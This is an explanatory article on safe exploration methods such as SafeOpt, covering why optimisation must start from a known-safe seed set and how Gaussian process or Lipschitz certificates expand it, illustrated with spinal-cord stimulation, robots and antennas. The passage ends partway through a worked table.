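# Safe exploration from a known-safe starting set

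## What problem does safe exploration solve?

Safe exploration is the problem of improving a system by trial and error when a bad trial could injure a person or break a machine. It arises in machine learning and control engineering when no model is good enough to compute the right settings beforehand. One family of methods, safe-set expansion, starts from at least one setting known to be harmless and tries a new one only when data from earlier trials and some stated assumptions show that it is harmless too.

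A therapist treating a patient with a spinal cord injury has to decide how to drive an array of electrodes that a surgeon has placed over the spinal cord. Electrode placement, frequency, intensity, pulse width, waveform and stimulation mode all affect the outcome, according to *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery*, and the number of combinations is very large. In practice, investigators mostly test one configuration after another and keep whichever gives the best muscle activity and movement, as *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes. In neurostimulation more broadly, some clinicians have the patient try a setting and compare it with the last one, which *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* likens to trying on glasses.

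A therapist can only learn how a therapy setting affects a particular patient by trying it, and the trial itself can hurt the patient. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses this as a motivating case for its algorithm, SafeOpt. SafeOpt relies on the fact that similar therapies tend to have similar effects, so a therapist can start close to what is already known to be safe and work outwards.

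### The problem stated formally

Call each setting that the therapist could try a decision, $x$, and the set of all of them $D$. An unknown function $f$ gives every decision its true value, for instance the strength of the muscle response. In round $t$ the therapist picks a decision $x_t$ and observes

$$y_t = f(x_t) + n_t,$$

where $n_t$ is random noise. The aim is to find a decision with a high $f$, subject to

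$$f(x_t) \ge h \quad \text{for every round } t.$$

A decision is safe if its true value is at or above the safety threshold $h$. Because $f$ is unknown, nobody knows at the start which decisions are safe, apart from the one or more that the method assumes are safe.

The condition applies to $f$, the noise-free value, so a noisy reading above or below $h$ does not prove whether a decision is safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the limit on the noisy value of each run. The choice matters because noise can have different sources. If it comes from the sensor, the patient feels the true value. If it comes from the process, as in a reactor whose temperature varies from run to run under identical settings, a run can cross the limit even when the average is well inside it.

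In this first version, a single function $f$ measures both how good a decision is and how safe it is. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt this way on recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. They required the muscle response to stay above a threshold, reasoning that bad configurations set back rehabilitation and are often painful. The muscle response was only a proxy for pain, so a painful setting that produced a strong response would have passed.

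Robots make the weakness obvious. A controller with high gain, meaning one that reacts strongly to small errors, may follow its target very closely on average and still overshoot, demanding more from the motors than they can give. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, therefore separated the two jobs. Performance stays with $f$, and safety goes to one or more further unknown functions $g_1, \dots, g_q$:

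$$\max_{x \in D} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

Setting every threshold to zero loses no generality, because subtracting $h$ from a safety quantity moves its threshold from $h$ to zero. A safety quantity $g_i$ might be the smallest distance between a robot and an obstacle during a run. Each trial returns noisy measurements of performance and every safety quantity, and every decision tried must satisfy all the constraints.

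### Predicting a decision that nobody has tried

Most of the methods build on Bayesian optimization, a way of finding a good decision with few trials when each trial is slow or expensive. In each round, a statistical model fitted to the results so far predicts the value of every decision, with an uncertainty for each prediction. A selection rule uses the predictions to pick the next decision, someone runs the trial, and the result updates the model. Of the 110 studies on real hardware that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, all but one used a Gaussian process as the model.

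A Gaussian process models the unknown values $f(x)$ as random quantities that follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. The kernel $k(x, x')$ is a function that specifies how strongly the values of two decisions are related. For the usual kernels, the relation weakens with distance at a rate set by a parameter called the length scale. The squared exponential kernel describes very smooth functions, while kernels of the Matérn family allow rougher ones. Choosing a kernel means making a substantive assumption about the patient or the machine before most of the data exist.

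After $t$ trials, and with a prior prediction of zero everywhere, the model's prediction for any decision $x$ has mean and variance

$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{y}_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_t$ lists the measurements, $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each decision already tried, $\mathbf{K}_t$ holds the kernel values among the tried decisions, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is the noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of past measurements, with generally more weight on trials closely related to $x$. The variance is $k(x,x)$ before any data and falls as related trials provide information about $x$. The second formula does not contain $\mathbf{y}_t$,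 so with the kernel fixed, the uncertainty depends on where the trials took place and not on their results.

From these two quantities come the confidence bounds, a lower limit $\ell_t(x)$ and an upper limit $u_t(x)$:

$$\ell_t(x) = \mu_{t-1}(x) - \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}(x), \qquad u_t(x) = \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

The confidence multiplier $\beta$ is the number of predicted standard deviations between the prediction and each bound.

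For example, suppose the therapist has tried one decision and measured $y = 1$. The noise variance is 0.1, $k(x,x) = 1$ for every decision, the safety threshold is 0 and $\beta = 2$. The formulas then give the following for the tried decision, a close neighbour and a distant decision.

| Decision | Kernel value with the tried decision | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
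|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already tried | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.51 |
| Close neighbour | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 1.71 |
| Distant | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.00 | −1.90 | 2.08 |

The neighbouring decision's lower bound is just above the threshold, even though nobody has tried that decision. The single trial gives almost no information about the distant decision. Two standard deviations is only a convenient choice here. A guarantee that covers every decision in every round needs a value of $\beta$ derived from further assumptions.

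There are two such assumptions, and both limit how badly an untried decision can surprise the experimenter. The simpler is Lipschitz continuity, which caps the rate at which $f$ can change:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \, d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two decisions and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the true value at 2 milliamperes lies 3 units above the threshold and $L$ is 6 units per milliampere. The value cannot then reach the threshold within less than half a milliampere, so every setting from 1.5 to 2.5 milliamperes is safe. The argument needs no probability at all, but it does need a trustworthy $L$.

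Every kernel has a family of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which can be built by adding up weighted copies of the kernel centred on different decisions. The RKHS norm measures how complicated a function is relative to that kernel. In the table, the tried decision and its close neighbour have a kernel value of 0.95 between them. A function equal to 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.0. A function equal to 1 at the first and −1 at the second must have a norm of at least 6.3, because its values differ sharply at two decisions that the kernel treats as similar. If we can justify assuming a norm below 6, we can therefore rule out that drop.

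This assumption does not require $f$ to be random. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that an adversary could have picked the function, provided its norm stays within the bound. Sui and colleagues add that on a finite set of decisions, with a sufficiently rich kernel, every function has a finite norm. But the guarantee requires a specific upper bound on the norm, which cannot be determined just from knowing that the norm is finite.

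### Why ordinary exploration is unsafe

A widely used selection rule came from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. Their algorithm, GP-UCB, picks the decision with the highest upper confidence bound:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in D} \; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

In Srinivas and colleagues' notation, the multiplier is $\beta_t^{1/2}$ and changes from round to round. The rule can choose a decision because the model predicts a high value for it or because the model's prediction for it is very uncertain. The second reason makes the rule explore. Srinivas and colleagues note that always picking the highest prediction tends to get stuck at a mediocre decision.

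It also makes the rule dangerous. In the table, the distant decision has the lowest prediction but the highest upper bound, 2.08, so GP-UCB tries it next. Under the same model, the probability that its true value lies below the threshold is about 46 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for the close neighbour. The formula uses neither $h$ nor the lower bound, and the search runs over all of $D$.

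Nor does the theory behind GP-UCB penalise a disaster in the way a therapist would. Srinivas and colleagues measure success by regret, the loss in performance compared with always choosing the best decision $x^*$. After $T$ rounds the total is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( f(x^*) - f(x_t) \big),$$

and they prove, for common kernels, that the average $R_T/T$ shrinks to zero. One terrible trial among ten thousand hardly moves an average. For one of their own examples, finding the warmest spot in a building by switching on sensors one at a time, this is entirely reasonable, since a poor choice wastes a little battery. A patient cannot average an injury away.

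Other standard rules are no safer. Always trying the most uncertain decision is the fastest way to learn about $f$, but it lacks even GP-UCB's preference for high predictions. Methods for finding where a function crosses a threshold sample on both sides of it, as Sui and colleagues observe, so they are unsafe by design.

Sui and colleagues compared GP-UCB with SafeOpt, which tries only decisions it has certified as safe. On random functions drawn to match the model's assumptions, a number of GP-UCB's trials fell below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt's very rarely did. They also tested both on a public set of film ratings, using the average rating as the threshold. For one user, who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top mark, GP-UCB recommended *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave* and then *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. SafeOpt's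 first four recommendations all met the threshold.

The rat recordings, which covered 351 stimulations in 126 distinct electrode configurations, showed the same pattern. GP-UCB violated the threshold fairly quickly, while SafeOpt explored a large part of what it could safely reach. This is decent evidence that GP-UCB is unsafe, but weaker evidence that SafeOpt would be safe with a new patient, because Sui and colleagues had fitted the kernel to experimental data of this kind. A therapist starting with an unfamiliar patient may have no such data.

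### What counts as safe

Researchers use "safe" for several different requirements, and a method that meets one can fail another badly. The strictest, used in the formal problem, is that every trial must be safe. Because the data are noisy, methods can guarantee this only with high probability, usually over the whole run at once. This requirement is the natural standard when one unsafe trial does damage that later trials cannot repair.

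Constrained Bayesian optimization is much less strict than safe Bayesian optimization, because only the final answer has to satisfy the constraints and the search may violate them along the way. One common rule multiplies the improvement expected from a decision by the probability that the decision is feasible, so a likely violation lowers a decision's score without excluding it. Stenger and colleagues rightly separate the two problems in their survey, since they look almost identical when written down. An engineer who tunes a controller in simulation and wants the finished product to keep its overshoot under a limit needs constrained optimization. Methods that allow a fixed number of failures fall between the two.

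Conservative bandits protect a running total. A multi-armed bandit is the standard model of repeated choice among options, called arms, whose average payoffs are unknown. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company, Zonlex, that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its present revenue at any point. If the default website earns $b$ per round on average and the version chosen in round $s$ earns $m_s$ on average, the requirement is

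$$\frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_t}{t} \ge (1 - \alpha)\, b \quad \text{after every round } t,$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ for Zonlex.

The constraint works like a savings account. Suppose the default earns 100 a day and the company must average at least 90. Each day on the default adds 10 to the account, and a day on a website that earns nothing removes 90, so nine days on the default cover one such day. Before each experiment, Wu and colleagues' algorithm calculates a lower confidence bound on the balance and returns to the default if the experiment might overdraw the account. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the scheme to systems that move through a series of states. This accounting is sensible for a company, but for the therapist it would allow one harmful session after nine comfortable ones.

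*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter variant, in which the reward in each round must be at least a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of what the baseline would have earned in that round. The learner therefore can't use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset a later shortfall, and the requirement is again a threshold on every trial, set by the baseline's known reward.

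Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, go a step further, and theirs does count as another definition of safety. They consider a trial of a new blood pressure drug that must not do much worse than the standard treatment would have done. The difficulty is that a patient who gets the new drug does not get the old one, so nobody ever observes the outcome to compare with. Writing $Y(x_t)$ for the patient's outcome and $Y(x_t^{\text{soc}})$ for the unobserved outcome under the standard of care, they require

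$$Y(x_t) - Y(x_t^{\text{soc}}) \ge -\omega$$

in all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the trials, where $\omega$ is a tolerance that the user sets. The threshold now moves from trial to trial, and the algorithm has to estimate it. To do so they use conformal prediction, a technique that turns a predictor's past errors into an interval with a chosen rate of coverage, and they compare the new treatment with the upper end of that interval.

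The estimate uses up part of the allowance. If 5 per cent of trials may violate the condition and the interval misses the true value 1 per cent of the time, the algorithm has to aim for about 4 per cent. With four estimated quantities, each missed 1 per cent of the time, about 1 per cent is left. Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction, film ratings and synthetic data, and it stayed within its limits. They say that controlling the rate of violations is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine. That seems right, because the rate measures how often the new drug does worse than the tolerance allows, but not how much worse. Unlike the other definitions, this one has a moving threshold. Its permitted rate of violations comes from earlier work on looser safety rules.

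### Where the idea came from

The early work dealt with machines that pass through a series of states. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted to run a gas turbine at high output without setting off a "humming" in the combustion chamber that can damage it. They called a step fatal if its reward falls below a threshold. They saw that avoiding fatal steps one at a time is not enough, because many states in their simulated turbine have a harmless current reward but lead to damage whatever actions follow. They proposed a learned safety function, which estimates the worst reward still to come after an action, and a backup policy that returns the machine to familiar states.

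In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that this approach relies on a best estimate of how the machine behaves and ignores its uncertainty. They gave a small example of a plan that looks safe under the average of two equally likely models but is unsafe once one accounts for not knowing which model is true. They defined a plan as safe if, whenever someone calls the machine back, it can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. A learner flying a model helicopter does much the same by staying low enough to shut the engine off and land. Deciding whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so they substituted a stricter condition that a computer can check.

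In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) wanted to measure systems such as combustion engines without entering critical regions. They used a Gaussian process to classify operating points as safe or unsafe, and proved an upper bound on the probability of failure. Their goal was to model the system accurately rather than find its best setting.

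In the same year, Sui and colleagues turned to the search for the best setting. They also stopped modelling a machine that moves between states. In their problem, each trial leaves the system unchanged. This made the problem less general but allowed simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) soon brought the method back to machines that move between states. The need for a known-safe start remained throughout these changes. Hans and colleagues had required exploration to begin in a safe state, and Sui and colleagues require a seed set, $S_0$, of decisions known to be safe before the first trial.

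## Why must at least one decision be known to be safe in advance?

Without a seed set, no method can guarantee that its first trial will be safe. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that could be the true $f$, given what the therapist knows beforehand. Suppose that for every decision in $D$, $\mathcal{F}$ contains at least one function that puts it below the safety threshold. Then any decision the therapist tries first may be unsafe. A therapist who insists on a guarantee therefore tries nothing and gets no measurement. $\mathcal{F}$ stays the same, so the therapist faces the same problem in every later round.

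The way out is prior knowledge that excludes every function under which some particular decision $x_0$ would be unsafe:

$$f(x_0) \ge h \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

A seed is a decision known to be safe in advance. A Lipschitz constant alone does not provide one, because lowering the whole function by a fixed amount could make every decision unsafe without changing how fast the function varies. Picking the first decision at random helps only in special cases. If the therapist knew that only one of 1,000 settings was harmful, a random pick would be safe 99.9 per cent of the time, which may be good enough. But that is already a lot to know about an unfamiliar patient.

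Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions, since nobody would know where to start. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) makes the same point about rewards that depend linearly on the decision. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes an extreme case, the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action is unboundedly good, the other is unboundedly bad, and a learner can only guess which is which.

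The therapist must also know *which* decision is safe. Sui and colleagues introduce the seed set as containing at least one safe decision, but their safety theorem holds only if every decision in it is safe. SafeOpt may try any of them, so even one unsafe seed among ten safe ones invalidates the guarantee.

### What a Gaussian process certifies before any data

Without a known-safe seed, there may be no decision that a Gaussian process can certify as safe, even though it gives every decision a prediction and confidence bounds before any measurements are taken. With a prior prediction of zero and $k(x,x) = 1$, the bounds are $-\beta$ and $+\beta$ everywhere. If the safety threshold is 0 and $\beta = 2$, every decision has a lower bound of −2 and an even chance of being unsafe, so none can be certified.

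SafeOpt gives each seed an initial interval from $h$ to infinity and every other decision the whole number line, instead of using these prior bounds. The initial intervals therefore encode that the seeds are safe, but not by how much.

If instead $h = -2.5$, the lower bound of −2 is above the threshold for every decision, so the model certifies all of $D$ without any trials. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, work out when this happens and set the case aside as of no interest for safe learning. An engineer could still create this case by accident, because engineers commonly rescale measurements to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the only measurements so far come from comfortably safe seeds, the rescaled threshold may well lie at −2.5, and the model will then treat every distant decision as if it resembled the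 seeds.

An informative prior can also certify a small part of $D$. Suppose the therapist sets the prior prediction to 3 for all currents below 1 milliampere. The lower bound there is $3 - 2 = 1$, so all those currents pass. The therapist has written the seed set into the prior. Priors and seeds are equivalent in the same way in Khezeli and Bitar's linear model. If the unknown weights form a vector of length at most $S$, the reward of an arm $x$ is at least $-S\lVert x \rVert$. With $S = 2$ and an arm of length 0.5, the worst case is $-1$, so the arm is a seed for any threshold below $-1$. This knowledge has to be correct before the first trial, whether it is called a prior or a seed.

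### A safe seed can still be useless

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) shows that having a seed does not guarantee progress. In its setting, a decision is safe when the unknown safety function is at or below a limit, the reverse of the earlier condition. After each trial, the algorithm keeps the safety functions that still fit the data. The optimistic set contains every decision that is safe under at least one remaining function, and the pessimistic set contains those that are safe under all of them. A learner that must not violate the constraint may choose only from the pessimistic set, so it makes progress only if trials in that set eliminate enough functions for the set to grow.

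In one simple case it never grows. Let a decision be a vector $a$ of $d$ numbers, let $f$ be a vector of $d$ unknown weights with length at most 1, and let the constraint be

$$f \cdot a \le 0,$$

with the single seed $a = 0$. The seed is certainly safe, because $f \cdot 0 = 0$ whatever $f$ is. For the same reason a trial at 0 returns pure noise and eliminates no $f$. Any other decision $a$ remains suspect, since a weight vector pointing in the same direction as $a$ would give a positive value. After a million trials the pessimistic set is still $\{0\}$.

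The example is striking because at least half of all directions are safe, whatever $f$ is, and linear functions are among the easiest to learn. Standard algorithms would quickly estimate $f$ from trials at points other than 0. For the therapist, the seed at 0 is like an electrode array with the current switched off, if the only safety reading is always zero without current. It harms nobody, but the therapist could run a thousand sessions this way without learning which way to turn the dial.

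Sridharan and Yoo generalise this trap to a non-expandable set, $P^*$, with three properties:

1. Every decision in $P^*$ is safe.
2. Even perfect knowledge of the safety function on $P^*$ certifies nothing outside it. For each outside decision, some function that agrees with the true one throughout $P^*$ makes that decision unsafe.
3. The best decision in $P^*$ is worse than the best safe decision overall by at least $c^*$.

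Their Proposition 4.6 says that if such a set exists, any learner that guarantees safety in every round has

$$\text{Regret}_T \ge T c^*.$$

The proof assumes that the learner's seed set is all of $P^*$. This can only help the learner, but it still cannot justify trying a decision outside $P^*$, so it loses at least $c^*$ every round. With $c^* = 0.1$, it loses at least 100 over 1,000 rounds, however it chooses its trials.

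Two safe regions separated by an unsafe gap are a less odd case than $\{0\}$, but they can prevent expansion in much the same way. Li and colleagues prove that a Gaussian process with a standard kernel cannot certify decisions beyond a certain distance from its data. In their example, with ten measurements, a threshold of 0 and $\beta = 2$, that distance is about 0.56, while the second safe region lies more than 0.7 away. The distance grows as data accumulate, so the second region might be certifiable after a thousand measurements, but in their illustration further trials in the first region left the certified set almost unchanged.

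### How much the seed's size matters

Sridharan and Yoo's linear example becomes solvable when the seed set includes decisions in every direction around the seed. Let the constraint be $f \cdot a \le b$, with $b$ positive, and let the seed set be the ball of all decisions of length at most $b$. Since all of these decisions are known to be safe, we also know that $f$ has length at most 1. If $f$ were longer, the decision of length $b$ pointing along $f$ would violate the constraint, even though it is in the seed set.

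The algorithm then takes a promising decision from the optimistic set and shrinks it towards 0 until it lies in the pessimistic set. The shortened trial still measures $f$ in the direction of interest, only with a weaker signal. As the estimate improves, the algorithm needs to shrink its choices less. For linear losses, the regret satisfies

$$\text{Regret}_T = O\!\left(\frac{d}{b}\sqrt{T}\,\log\frac{T}{d\delta}\right)$$

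with probability at least $1 - 3\delta$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving $b$ doubles the bound, and the learner needs four times as many rounds to bring the bound on average regret back down. As $b$ approaches zero the bound grows without limit, which fits the hopeless case above.

In this example $b$ is both the radius of the seed ball and the distance between the safety value at 0 and the limit. That distance, the safety margin, turns out to matter even when the seed is a single decision. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, study linear problems with one known safe decision and prove a regret bound that contains the factor

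$$1 + \frac{\Delta}{\Gamma},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much worse the seed performs than the best safe decision and $\Gamma$ is the seed's safety margin. They cite an earlier proof that some growth of this kind is unavoidable when the margin shrinks.

A mediocre seed with $\Delta = 1$ and $\Gamma = 0.5$ gives a factor of 3. A much better seed that is close to the limit, with $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\Gamma = 0.02$, gives a factor of 11. Judged by this bound alone, the therapist should start from the mediocre setting.

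Khezeli and Bitar call the margin between the known arm's reward and the safety threshold an "exploration budget", and their algorithm uses it to mix the known arm with an exploratory one. Suppose the known arm earns 1, the threshold is 0.8 and the exploratory arm could earn as little as −1. A mixture containing a fraction $\rho$ of the exploratory arm earns at least $1 - 2\rho$, so the first mixture may contain up to 10 per cent of it. If the known arm earned only 0.8, the first mixture could not include the exploratory arm at all.

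A margin helps only if trials at the seed can distinguish between the possible safety functions. For problems with finitely many decisions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two candidate functions differ by at least $\Delta_0$ on some seed decision, and their regret bound grows with $1/\Delta_0$. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) describes earlier work in which enough trials of the seed set alone can certify a region that includes the best safe decision. Losalka and Scarlett (2024) say in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* that this approach suits only functions that have finitely many unknown weights or are extremely smooth.

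### Where seeds come from

Finding a seed is trivial in tests on invented functions, because the researchers know the functions' true values. For each function they generated, Sui and colleagues picked 100 random decisions whose true value was above the threshold. Such tests show what an algorithm does with a good seed, but not how hard it is to find one.

Current practice is the most natural source of a known-safe decision. A machine that already works can start from its present setting, and for a clinical trial Khezeli and Bitar suggest starting from the best combination of treatments found to date. For mobile-phone antennas, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, suggest starting from settings that engineers already use, although in their simulations they drew the starting points at random from a safe range. However, a good record under past conditions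 does not guarantee safety under new ones. An antenna tilt that served everyone last month may leave users without coverage when traffic moves, and a treatment that is best on average may harm the next patient. An efficient plant may also run so close to its limits that its present setting, though safe, leaves little margin for exploration.

Losalka and Scarlett consider problems in which increasing one variable, $s$, always moves the safety quantity towards its limit, as a higher dose of many drugs raises toxicity. If a dose is safe, so is every lower dose with the other variables unchanged, but this does not guarantee that the lowest dose is safe. Losalka and Scarlett therefore assume that $s = 0$ is safe for *every* value of the other variables, and say that an ordinary seed set would do instead.

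The assumption gives the algorithm a safe starting point in every part of the decision space, so it can aim for the best safe decision overall rather than the best one reachable from a single starting point. The paper calls the assumption natural because zero is the most cautious choice, which is usually reasonable for a single drug. In its example of a drug combination, however, $s$ is the dose of one drug and the other variables are the doses of the rest. The assumption then means that any permitted dose of the other drugs is safe as long as the patient takes none of the first, and somebody would have to restrict the permitted doses to ensure this. The lowest setting is also not always the cautious one. In the spinal cord experiment, the muscle response had to stay *above* a threshold, and zero current would have produced no response.

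Seeds can come from a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Li and colleagues mention simulation as a possible source of prior data and point out that such data need not satisfy the safety constraint. However, a seed that is safe in simulation may be unsafe in reality if the simulator omits a relevant effect. For example, a simulator that doesn't model motor heating can label a setting safe even though it would burn out the motor.

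**A related task** is the source that Li and colleagues test in detail. They fit one Gaussian process jointly to an old task and a new one. In their simplest model, the new function is the old function plus an independent difference. Suppose the numbers are the same as in the earlier example, with one measurement of 1, a noise variance of 0.1, a total prior variance of 1, a threshold of 0 and $\beta = 2$, but the measurement comes from a previous patient and nobody has tried the setting on the new one.

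| Share of the new patient's prior variance that comes from the old patient's function | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 50 per cent | 0.83 | 0.76 | −0.69 | No |

The predictions are almost the same. The conclusion depends on how similar the therapist assumes the two patients are, and the measurement from the old patient cannot confirm that assumption. Li and colleagues rely on the assumption only in part, since each of their experiments also starts with 10 or 20 safe measurements on the new task, and they adjust the model as new data arrive.

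Their results show both the appeal and the risk. They compared their transfer method with ordinary safe learning and with a competing method that learns a prior from the old task and keeps it fixed. The first three numeric columns give the average number of separate safe regions each method found. The last gives the share of each method's chosen trials that were safe on data from a real engine.

| Method | One-dimensional test | Two-dimensional test | Branin test function | Safe trials, engine data |
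|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 95.4% |
| Transfer | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2.00 | 93.6% |
| Fixed prior from the old task | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 76.5% |

Transfer clearly lets the learner cross gaps between safe regions that ordinary expansion cannot. But the tests favoured transfer, because Li and colleagues kept only generated problems in which the new task had at least two separate safe regions and each region shared some safe area with the old task. A learner working on a real machine cannot exclude problems in which the old task is misleading.

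The engine results are less reassuring, because the rates of unsafe trials exceeded the roughly 2.3 per cent that the setting nominally tolerates. Li and colleagues present these figures as a check that their methods choose trials safely, but ordinary safe learning had twice the tolerated rate and transfer nearly three times. The fixed prior led to about 47 unsafe trials out of 200, though that method normally learns from several old tasks and here had only one. Its result still shows what can happen when a learner relies on a safety model from elsewhere and does not update it.

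Castell Blasco and Bouton are more cautious about borrowed data. Their algorithm still requires a known safe setting for the antenna it is tuning. It then borrows ten data points from the most similar antenna and gives them less weight than real trials. If it has no data yet on the tilt, for example, it judges similarity by comparing how the antennas respond to changes in beam width. When the antennas were well matched, it found the best tilt about seven trials sooner than the version of SafeOpt for several constraints, which could save a week in a network where each trial takes a day. With the worst matches, it was neither faster nor slower than SafeOpt.

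That last result is reassuring about speed, but it doesn't settle whether bad donors cause unsafe trials, because the safety model also uses the borrowed data. In one of Castell Blasco and Bouton's illustrations, the borrowed points created three separate certified regions before the algorithm had explored them. Each region is in effect a new seed based on another antenna's record. They suggest requiring a minimum similarity in future, which seems a sensible precaution.

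### Can anything replace the seed?

Full knowledge of the constraint removes the difficulty. If an engineer has an exact formula for the forces that break a robot arm, the algorithm can exclude every dangerous setting from the start. Every safe decision is then known in advance, and the algorithm only has to learn which one performs best. Liaw and Plaut note that such knowledge may not be available in practice.

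A learner that can ask an expert relies on the expert to know which decisions are safe. Liaw and Plaut describe a body of work in which a learner may ask a mentor a limited number of questions when it meets something unfamiliar. Each decision the mentor approves is a seed that the learner gets on request instead of at the start. The learner therefore need not know beforehand which seeds it will want, and the mentor can point to a safe region on the far side of a gap. This works only if the mentor knows the answer, and a specialist who has never treated this patient may know no more than the therapist.

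Abstaining needs no expertise, but it is itself a decision known to be safe in advance, so allowing it does not remove the requirement. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner receives an input in each round and either commits to an existing policy or abstains. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining always earns exactly 0, so the learner has a safe seed from the beginning. This seed is useless for exploration, because a learner that abstains finds out nothing about what committing would have earned.

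To make learning possible, Liaw and Plaut add two assumptions. First, the reward for committing must be positive at the origin, a reference input that represents a completely familiar situation. Second, that reward must change with the input no faster than a Lipschitz constant $L$ allows. Together, these assumptions mean that committing at distance $r$ from the origin can lose at most $Lr$. The familiar situation is therefore the informative seed, and the learner falls back on abstention elsewhere. Their algorithm still incurs some losses, but it learns within a trusted region around the origin, where the loss from mistakes is limited.

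They also prove that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Two reward functions fit the assumptions equally well. Under the first, committing always earns 1, and under the second, it earns $1 - LT$. A learner that never commits loses $T$ in total if the first is true. A learner that commits even once loses $LT - 1$ if the second is true. Either way, the possible loss grows linearly with $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee low average regret.

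Doing nothing can be harmful. A patient with dangerously high blood pressure needs some treatment, and a helicopter can't just stop in mid-flight, which is why moving machines need backup controllers. Someone must therefore establish that doing nothing is safe, just as for any other seed.

Allowing some violations is the only alternative that removes the need for a known-safe decision. In Sridharan and Yoo's linear example, a learner that may break the limit can try a decision away from 0, measure the result and start to learn $f$. They show that a learner can choose directly from the optimistic set if only the sum of the constraint values has to stay small relative to the number of rounds. In that sum, very safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. Gangrade and Saligrama use a stricter measure that adds up only the violations, so safe rounds can't offset them. One of their algorithms requires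 only that some safe decision exists, not that it is known in advance. Its regret and total violation both grow roughly as $\sqrt{d^3 T}$, so the average violation per round shrinks towards zero.

The learner knows least at the beginning, so its first trials risk safety violations that later improvement cannot undo.

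## How can one trial show that an untried decision is safe?

A trial at the seed is evidence about other settings only if the therapist assumes a limit on how much the response can differ between settings. Safe-set expansion uses that assumption in a certificate, a calculation showing that an untried decision's true value is at or above the threshold. Of the two common certificates, one relies on a Lipschitz constant, and the other takes the untried decision's lower confidence bound directly from the Gaussian process.

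### The Lipschitz certificate

Suppose the data give a lower confidence bound $\ell(x)$ for some decision $x$, and the bound is correct, so that $f(x) \ge \ell(x)$. Between $x$ and another decision $x'$ the function can fall by at most $L\,d(x,x')$. Therefore

$$f(x') \ge f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge \ell(x) - L\,d(x,x'),$$

and $x'$ is safe whenever

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

Put differently, $x$ vouches for everything within a distance of $(\ell(x)-h)/L$. In each round SafeOpt applies this test from every decision already in its safe set, and a new decision needs only one such parent to pass:

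$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' \in D : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\}.$$

Suppose a dial has 16 settings, spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 1.5. The threshold is $h = 0$, the Lipschitz constant is $L = 4$, and the seed is 0.2. As in the first version of the problem, $f$ measures both how good and how safe a setting is. Before the first trial, the therapist knows only that $f(0.2) \ge 0$, which doesn't show that any other setting is safe. Trials then produce the following lower bounds.

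| Setting tried | Lower bound | Reach (bound divided by 4) | Certified settings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.4 |
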